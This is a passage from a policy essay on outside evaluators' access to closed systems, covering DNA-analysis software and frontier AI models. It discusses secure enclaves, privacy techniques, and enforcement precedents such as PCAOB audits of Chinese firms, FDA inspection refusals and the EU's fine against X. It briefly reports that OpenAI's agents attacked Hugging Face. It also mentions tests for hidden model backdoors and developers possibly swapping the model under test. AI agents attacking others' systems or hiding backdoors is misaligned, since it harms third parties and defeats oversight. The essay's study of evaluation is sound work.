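Sectra's experts could still read the code without AI, so the order did not deny Sectra access. A similar order could matter more to a defendant with little money. Cybergenetics estimates that reading all of TrueAllele's code would take one person years, whereas an AI tool could pick out suspicious passages for the expert to check. A defence lawyer should therefore ask the judge to name the permitted tools in the protective order and require the developer to supply an offline computer, instead of leaving the developer to approve software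 later.

### Theft of the model

Source code for a DNA program may be worth millions of dollars to a competitor. The weights of an advanced AI model could be worth far more, and a thief could remove the model's safeguards. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks of outside testing, including theft of the model, tampering, stolen login details and accounts that still work after the evaluation ends.

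Hurel and colleagues, who work with the British defence think tank RUSI, drew on workshops and interviews with 39 experts. Their list is a sensible guide to what could go wrong, but Google supported the project, and the severity ratings are the experts' judgements, not counts of real leaks. Charnock and colleagues think a leak by an evaluator is unlikely.

The risk also depends on what the evaluator gets. In the release case, the developer is about to let paying customers query the model, so letting one vetted evaluator query it a few weeks earlier adds very little risk of theft. A version without safeguards is more dangerous, because a dishonest evaluator could use it to plan a cyberattack. Even the word probabilities offered at AL2 can reveal some details of a model's design.

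One safeguard is to keep the model on the developer's servers and let the evaluator run white-box tests through a controlled connection. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access, because the evaluator can run almost any analysis without being able to copy the weights. The developer has to build and supervise the connection, and working through it may slow the evaluator down.

Another way to protect secrets is to bring the evaluator to the developer's office. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer this in principle because the developer keeps full control of the weights. With remote testing, an evaluator might leave a password in an unsecured file, or government hackers might break into the evaluator's network.

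An on-site inspection can still give the developer too much control. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, three METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. None of these limits is needed to keep the weights in the building. A judge or regulator should ask whether each restriction protects the secret or only shields the company from awkward findings.

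### Personal data

Training data and users' conversations may contain private information, so a developer can't simply hand them over. But an evaluator often needs only a statistic, such as how often a chatbot encourages self-harm.

OpenMined, a nonprofit, makes software called PySyft that lets researchers analyse data they can't see. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes its use at Dailymotion, a French video platform. Dailymotion put data about its recommendations on a secure server and gave outside researchers made-up data in the same format. The researchers used the made-up data to write a program to check whether the platform promoted sexually suggestive videos more than others. Dailymotion read the program, approved it and ran it on the real data. The researchers received the result, which showed that the platform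 did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

This avoided a long legal review, but Dailymotion could have rejected the question. Beers and Toner say that companies can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for refusing access. That is a little overstated, because software that hides the data doesn't help if the company vetoes every embarrassing question. Beers and Toner accept that some companies will refuse, and suggest that legislation could require them to cooperate with important research.

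Results can also reveal private facts. If a company reports that 41 users discussed a rare illness, and then 42 after one more person's records are added, anyone who knows whose records were added learns that this person discussed the illness. A technique called differential privacy adds random noise to the results to prevent this. If the noise changes each count by ten on average, a count of 10,000 is still accurate to about 0.1%, but the noise would hide a fault that affected only five people. Differential privacy therefore suits tests of average behaviour better than searches for rare failures.

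### National security

Governments worry about foreign access to powerful models, and a report on how a model helps with weapons could be dangerous to publish. The usual safeguard is to have security-cleared government staff do the testing. When Anthropic decided that the original Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release, AISI was the only evaluator outside the United States to get access, according to CEPA, a Washington policy institute. Within a week, AISI publicly warned that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure.

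AISI's report was useful to other countries because it was public. CEPA notes that governments don't want to rely on classified American assessments, which they can't check, or on the companies' own claims. If the full results must stay secret, the evaluator could at least publish what it was able to test and whether the model passed.

Foreign inspectors could visit a developer instead, but Tlaie and Farrell expect governments to resist this as a threat to their sovereignty and a cover for spying. AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which backs nuclear inspectors. A government's objection is also the hardest for a developer to overcome, because no technical safeguard helps if the government doesn't want foreigners to test the model.

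### The evaluator's secrets

Evaluators have secrets of their own. They need to keep their test questions private, as the Commission does, so that developers can't train models to pass them. Some questions about weapons are too dangerous to share. In a court case, the samples a defence expert chooses to run could reveal the defence's argument to the other side.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the problem using sets. Let $P_M$ be what the model's owner wants to keep private and $R_M$ what it needs to know about the evaluation. Let $P_E$ and $R_E$ be the same for the evaluator. There is a mutual privacy problem when both overlaps contain something:

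$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \varnothing.$$

The evaluator needs to examine the model's internal calculations, which the developer wants to keep secret. The developer needs to know that the evaluator isn't misusing the model, but monitoring every query would show the developer the evaluator's test questions.

Most outside tests use a connection that the developer runs, so the developer could record everything sent over it. Some companies promise certain customers that they won't keep any data, but Bucknall and colleagues note that it is unclear whether an evaluator could verify this. The makers of the ARC-AGI benchmark, a set of reasoning puzzles, don't send their fully private questions over such connections and use a "semi-private" set instead. The European Commission can require a developer to switch off logging, but a private evaluator has to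 negotiate for this.

Evaluators can also miss problems by keeping their methods secret. After METR, then called ARC, tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic's staff said they could have helped METR find more problems if they had known more about its methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that better access would provide much of the same benefit without making the evaluator less independent. An evaluator could also keep its questions secret during the first round of testing, then ask the developer to help with a second.

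### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer's hardware that encrypts the data it is working on, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. A test inside one typically works like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the program that will run the test.
2. The enclave loads the program, and the hardware issues a signed certificate identifying exactly what it loaded.
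3. Both sides check the certificate. The developer then sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions, which only the enclave can unlock.
4. The program puts the questions to the model inside the enclave.
5. The enclave releases only the results that both sides have agreed to release.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a trial of this method by OpenMined, Anthropic and AISI in 2024. The three organisations used public materials, the old language model GPT-2 and a set of biology questions, so a leak would have done no harm. Once the model and questions were in the enclave, the test took less than two hours. But Anthropic could read AISI's test program, and AISI could see the model's design, though not its weights.

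A more recent pilot involved real secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, and then Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI used unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry group that makes AI benchmarks, and the Singapore institute used its own. Neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the model's answers.

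The pilot is encouraging, partly because Tlaie and Farrell had been unsure in 2025 whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. But Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models. Ordinary black-box testing already hides the weights, so the pilot mainly benefited the evaluators, who could keep their questions secret. The pilot does not show that an evaluator could use an enclave to study a model's internal calculations or fine-tune it.

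The evaluators also had to trust the hardware, which was in Google's own data centres. Tlaie and Farrell warn that a very capable attacker might work out what is inside an enclave from its power use or timing. A certificate that the right program ran also doesn't prove that the developer supplied the same model it sells. The developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the weights it uses for customers, so that the evaluator could compare it with the model in the enclave.

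Other methods would require less trust in hardware. Homomorphic encryption, for example, allows calculations on data that stays encrypted, but Tlaie and Farrell say it is far from ready for modern language models. For a DNA program that runs on an ordinary workstation, an offline computer and a protective order would usually be enough.

### When a limited offer counts as a refusal

An offer of limited access is a refusal in practice if an evaluator who accepted it and found nothing wrong would barely change what a court, regulator or customer should believe about the system.

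If the chance of a serious fault is $p$, and the test would catch a share $d$ of such faults without raising false alarms, the chance of a fault after a clean result is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

In the earlier release example, a model that had passed its developer's own test still had a 3.2% chance of being dangerous. A clean result from an outside test that catches 70% of the remaining dangerous models would reduce this to about 1%. If the developer allows so few queries that the test would catch only 10%, a clean result would reduce it only to 2.9%. Access that limited should count as a refusal, even though the developer can truthfully say that an outsider tested the model.

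An evaluator can often estimate $d$ by planting known faults in another system and counting how many the proposed test finds. The answer depends on what the evaluator is investigating as well as on the access offered.

| Question | Offer | Is it a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the DNA program often include the wrong person? | The expert can run 500 of her own mixtures, but can't read the code | Probably not |
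| Does the program contain an undocumented step like the one in FST? | The same | Probably, unless the developer also provides design documents and bug reports |
| Can the model help a novice make a pathogen? | 20 business days at AL1 | Probably not |
| Can it do so? | The public version, with its filters on | Yes |
| Does the model have a hidden backdoor? | 20 business days at AL1 | Probably |

An evaluator could abuse this rule by always asking for more. To prevent that, before negotiations begin she should have to state which fault she is looking for and the least access she needs to find it. The developer can then propose a safer way to get the same result, such as an enclave or an on-site visit.

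If no safe way exists to give enough access, the developer may not deserve a penalty, but the result is still untested. In *Michaud*, for example, the court accepted the FBI's reason for withholding the code but still excluded the evidence.

Time limits can also make an offer of full access useless. Suppose the developer gives the defence expert all 170,000 lines of code two weeks before trial and forbids AI tools. At ten lines an hour, she could read 800 lines in two 40-hour weeks, less than 0.5% of the program. The judge should let her use suitable software, postpone the trial or treat the offer as a refusal.

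## Which remedies have led to access?

A court or regulator can penalize a refusal, but the evaluator gets access only if the penalty falls on someone who can grant it. Whether it does depends partly on who refused, which may be the party relying on the system's result, the vendor that supplied the system, or a government that told the vendor to keep outsiders away.

### Who pays for a refusal

| Remedy | The relying party refuses | Its vendor refuses | A government forbids access |
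|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | The relying party pays | The relying party pays, though the vendor may later lose customers | The relying party pays, which is fair only if it is the government |
| Adverse inference | The relying party pays | The relying party pays, even if it wanted the test | The relying party pays for a decision it didn't make |
| Fine | The relying party pays | The vendor pays | The company that obeyed the government pays |
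| Market closure | The relying party pays, if it sells the system | The vendor pays, and so do customers who need the product | The company, its customers and its investors pay |

When the relying party controls the system, as when someone sues a developer over its own model, all four remedies put pressure on the company that can grant access.

Excluding a result may put little pressure on a vendor to grant access. Suppose a DNA software company makes \$50,000 a year from each police laboratory, expects each one to stay for ten years, and believes that showing its code to defence experts would cost it \$1 million. If a court excludes one result and the laboratory cancels its licence, the company loses \$500,000, so it keeps the code secret. It would disclose the code only if it expected to lose more than two laboratories, and one defendant's victory is unlikely to cause that.

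Defendants who got to examine DNA source code generally did so because a judge had ordered disclosure. Excluding evidence has mostly not led to access. When the trial judge in *Chubbs* excluded the TrueAllele results, the prosecution won on appeal and the defence never saw the code. In *Michaud*, the government dropped its case rather than disclose its code. Exclusion did push Massachusetts to reform its breath-test laboratory, but there the state ran both the laboratory and the prosecutions.

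If a government forbids a company to give access, the company can't lawfully comply. Fining or banning the company can still lead to access if the government cares enough about the company to allow it, as China's government did in 2022.

### Chinese companies on American exchanges

After the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of companies that sell shares in the United States. Its inspectors read an auditor's working papers, which record what the auditor checked and found. Chinese authorities kept the inspectors out for more than a decade, according to Orrick's *PCAOB Secures Complete Inspection Access to Audits of Chinese Companies* (2022). Accounting Today's *PCAOB says it can’t inspect firms in China, Hong Kong* reported that the authorities offered access through cooperation agreements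 but prevented it in practice.

American regulators first tried penalising the auditors. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the big accounting firms for withholding working papers. The affiliates replied that Chinese law forbade them to hand the papers over. Four of them settled in 2015 for \$500,000 each and agreed to a procedure for future SEC requests, but the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board still could not carry out full inspections.

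The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law in December 2020, threatened a much larger group. A company's shares could no longer trade on an American exchange if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row (Securities Law Blog, *Final Rules On The Foreign Companies Accountable Act*, 2022), whether or not the PCAOB had found anything wrong with the accounts.

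On 16 December 2021, the PCAOB (2021) determined that it could not fully inspect audit firms based in mainland China or Hong Kong because of positions the Chinese authorities had taken. The SEC later identified more than 170 companies that used such auditors, according to the National Law Review. Bloomberg Law's *China ADR-Delisting Threat Eases as US Gets Access to Audits* (2022) estimated that about 200 companies were at risk of delisting, including Alibaba and JD.com.

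None of those companies could lift the restriction, but China softened its position in April 2022. In August it signed an agreement with the PCAOB that let inspectors choose which audits to examine without consulting Chinese officials, read complete working papers and interview the auditors' staff. That autumn about 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining two firms, according to the National Law Review's *PCAOB Confirms Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Auditing Firms*.

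The PCAOB reported in 2023 that in seven of the eight audits its inspectors looked at, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. This shows that the inspectors saw material that was unflattering to the firms, though it doesn't mean that the seven sets of accounts were false.

The PCAOB withdrew its determination on 15 December 2022, which restarted the three-year countdown. Later that month, Congress shortened the countdown to two years. The PCAOB planned regular inspections from early 2023, according to Vedder Price's *PCAOB Issues New HFCA Act Determination Report* (2023), and it can make a new determination if China obstructs them.

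This is the best evidence that closing a market can lead to access. More than ten years of negotiation and a modest penalty had failed to secure inspections, but inspectors were at work 21 months after the Act became law. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) credits the Act with giving the agency the leverage it needed. The PCAOB has an interest in saying so, but the timing supports it.

Beijing faced other pressures besides the Act. Chinese technology shares had fallen sharply by March 2022, and the government was already promising to support companies that listed abroad. It might have reached a deal without the Act, though probably a less complete one. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited costs and low trading volumes, but their departure may also have made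 it easier for China to open the remaining files.

An AI regulator could copy the Act's fixed deadline, but three years would be far too long for models that developers replace every few months. The Act's leverage would be harder to copy, because it came from Chinese companies wanting American investors more than those investors needed any particular Chinese company.

### Drugs from factories that turn inspectors away

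Since 2012, a drug has counted as adulterated under 21 U.S.C. 351(j) if the owner or operator of the factory delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses to let inspectors in. The FDA doesn't have to find any contamination. It is illegal to sell an adulterated drug in the United States, and the FDA can stop one at the border. This goes further than the agency's rule for laboratories, which only bars a company from using a study to support its application.

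Keeping inspectors waiting for records can count as delaying or limiting an FDA inspection. According to FDLI's *Drug CGMP During COVID-19* (2022), handing over records with unreasonable redactions also counts. FDA guidance allows for reasonable explanations, such as a practical reason why a company can't produce a record at once. AI law could use similar definitions for partial or late access.

The FDA seems to have used this power sparingly. Redica's *Delay, Denial, or Limiting of Inspections Since 2008* found that 12 of the agency's warning letters about manufacturing cited such conduct, eight of them in 2016.

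| Location of the site | Warning letters |
|---|---|
| China | 7 |
| India | 3 |
| Japan | 1 |
| United States | 1 |

The FDA sent drug and device makers 232 warning letters in its 2016 fiscal year, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Enforcement Trends*. About 3% cited obstruction, although the count of obstruction letters covers a slightly different period and range of products from the total.

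The provision may well have led to access, but these figures can't establish that it did. A low number could mean that the threat makes factories nearly always cooperate, or that the FDA rarely uses the provision. A warning letter also doesn't show whether the factory later let the inspectors in.

Eleven of the 12 letters went abroad, probably because the FDA has different powers there. Refusing an inspection inside the United States was already a crime, and the agency can ask a judge for a warrant. It can't force a factory in China or India to admit its inspectors, but it can turn away the factory's shipments. The European Commission is in a similar position with an American AI developer, because it can't easily search an office in San Francisco but may be able to stop sales in Europe.

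Drug makers already had reasons to cooperate before 2012. The FDA could refuse to approve a drug if it couldn't inspect the factory, and it could hold imports that appeared to come from a badly run factory. Some of the letters in Redica's count also predate the provision. The jump in 2016 might reflect more foreign inspections, or inspectors becoming more willing to report obstruction.

Factories and AI developers both deal with their regulators repeatedly. A factory that obstructs one inspection can expect a more suspicious inspector next time, and a developer will want to release another model within months. But most AI developers, unlike drug companies, don't need approval to release a new product, so they have less to fear from antagonizing an inspector.

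A threat to bar a product from the market is less credible when customers depend on it. The FDA has sometimes exempted drugs from import bans because patients might otherwise go without them. A regulator could face the same difficulty if hospitals or cyber-defence teams relied on a model whose developer had refused an evaluation.

### Researchers and platform data in Europe

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers a right to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts and likes. They need approval from a national regulator to get internal data, such as the results of a platform's own experiments.

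Voluntary access had been getting worse. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that X, formerly Twitter, withdrew free access for academic researchers in 2023, and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a popular tool for tracking posts, in 2024. Neither company had to prove that researchers could manage without these tools.

The right to public data took effect in 2023, but for the next five months X had no process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, found these details in a partly redacted copy of the Commission's decision against X, which the US House Judiciary Committee published. X told the Commission that three employees assessed the applications, all part-time. It sometimes asked an applicant for more information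 on one point and then rejected the application on another.

X could not plausibly claim that the data was secret, because it sold the same access to anyone willing to pay \$5,000 a month.

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. The rest was for X's advertising archive and its misleading blue check marks. The maximum fine was 6% of worldwide annual turnover, and the penalty was lower than expected, according to The Irish Times' *EU fines Elon Musk’s X €120m for transparency violations* (2025). In July 2026 the Commission fined the shopping site AliExpress €550 million.

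The Commission was unusually careful about who should pay. It addressed the decision to X's European company, two parent companies and Elon Musk (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*), so the subsidiary could not plead that its owners had made the choices. This would be a sensible precaution with AI developers, which often sell in Europe through a local company that has no control over the model.

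X also had 90 working days to propose a remedy, and could face daily penalties if it didn't. The Commission found X's first proposals inadequate and accepted a revised plan in July 2026. X promised eligible researchers free access, faster decisions and terms of service that don't forbid them from collecting public posts automatically. A board of national regulators thought the plan insufficient, mainly because the audit that would check it had weaknesses, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

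X probably made these promises more because of the deadline and the threat of daily penalties than because of the fine, which it owed whether or not it let researchers in. The AI Act's lack of a clear power to impose daily penalties on developers of general-purpose models could therefore be a weakness.

### A court order before an election

Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit in Berlin, got a court order for access sooner than the Commission got its plan. It wanted to study X posts about Hungary's April 2026 election, and sued when X refused it access. On 17 February, eight weeks before the vote, a Berlin court ordered X to provide the public data, without limits on quantity, until the end of June. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) describes the ruling as confirming that researchers have a right they can enforce themselves,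 in the country where they work.

The remedy was an order to open the system, not compensation or a penalty, and it came early enough to be useful. The evaluator in the release case has no right to such an order.

The same nonprofit had lost an earlier case about Germany's election because it waited too long to sue. In urgent cases, German judges typically expect applicants to act within one or two months. But under the Commission's decision, a platform's delay counts as excessive after two months, according to netzpolitik.org's *Digital Services Act*. A researcher who waits for the platform's answer until the delay is clearly unlawful may therefore be too late to get an urgent order.

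The order covered one research project and has expired, and it is unclear how far other courts will follow it. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) notes that the EU's own courts have not yet settled whether individuals can enforce the Act against platforms.

### Little proof of better access by late 2026

X has six months, until January 2027, to carry out its plan, and the audit comes after that. In early December 2026, it was therefore too early to say with confidence that the fine had worked. In July, *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) reported that none of the X applicants in a researcher-run tracker had received direct access. That sample may overrepresent frustrated applicants, since people are more likely to report a bad experience, but it gives no reason for optimism.

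X is also challenging the fine in court, and the US government has said it will support the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. X may be doing as little as possible because it expects to win, and a larger fine might not have changed that. It is also unusually hostile to researchers. In September 2026 it was still trying to revive a US lawsuit against two nonprofits that had collected posts to study hate speech, although the judges seemed sceptical (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*). A less combative company might have given researchers access after the Commission's first letter.

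Progress with Meta has also been slow. On 30 November 2026, the company accepted binding commitments to make it easier for users to report illegal posts and appeal against moderation decisions. The Commission was still investigating whether outsiders have an adequate tool for monitoring election debates in real time, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. The Commission had opened that investigation in April 2024, before Meta closed CrowdTangle.

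The newer route to internal data could help more, since it covers information researchers have never been able to see. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data so that researchers know what to request. The platforms still produce that data themselves, and a Commission official acknowledged in November that researchers would need to check it against other sources, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*. An AI evaluator who can run the model has an advantage because she can generate her own evidence.

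Article 40 is about to apply to an AI system. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine because it answers questions by searching the web. OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search function had about 159 million monthly users in the EU. The company has four months to meet the extra duties, which include a yearly outside audit and giving data to approved researchers, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026).

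This right to data could be valuable for studying, say, how often ChatGPT gives people false information about an election. It would do little for the evaluator in the release case. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function. The right to data also doesn't include a right to test an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

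### Leverage over AI developers

The regulators of auditors and drug factories can close a market, are the only authority that matters for that market, and expect to deal with the same companies again. The table compares their position with that of X's researchers and the two AI cases.

| | Chinese audits | Drug factories | X's data | AI models in the EU | DNA software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
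| Can anyone close the market? | Yes, after a fixed period | Yes, the drug becomes illegal to sell | Only in extreme cases, with a court involved | Yes, if the Commission chooses to | Only if laboratories stop buying or courts stop admitting results |
| Is there a single gatekeeper? | Yes | Yes | Largely, though national courts can also order access | Yes, for sales in the EU | No |
| Do the two sides meet again? | Yes, at regular inspections | Yes, at later inspections | The Commission does, but one researcher may not | Yes, with each new model | The laboratory does, but the defendant doesn't |

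The EU has most of the powers it needs to enforce access to general-purpose models, but the Commission must decide each time whether to use them, possibly during a trade dispute with Washington. A law could remove some of that discretion. For example, it could ban a developer from signing up new customers, starting 30 days after a missed access deadline, unless a court suspended the ban. Existing customers could keep using the model, which would make the threat more believable than a threat of immediate shutdown. The developer could end the ban at any time by giving the evaluator access.

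No single body controls access to DNA software, so each defendant has to argue for it again before a different judge. States could create such a body. New York's forensic commission already approves the DNA programs that the state's public laboratories use, and it could refuse to approve any program whose developer turns away qualified defence experts. The developer would then risk losing every public laboratory in the state, instead of one result in one trial. In the earlier example, losing three laboratories would be enough to make the company allow access.

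A refusal by the developer's own government is the hardest to overcome. When the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI, Britain could in theory have threatened to ban those models. But a ban would have denied British companies some of the best tools available, and the developers would have lost only one fairly small market. The EU is a much larger market, but its companies also depend on American models. China gave way in 2022 partly because its companies wanted something the United States controlled, but in this dispute the United States already controlled the models that other countries wanted.
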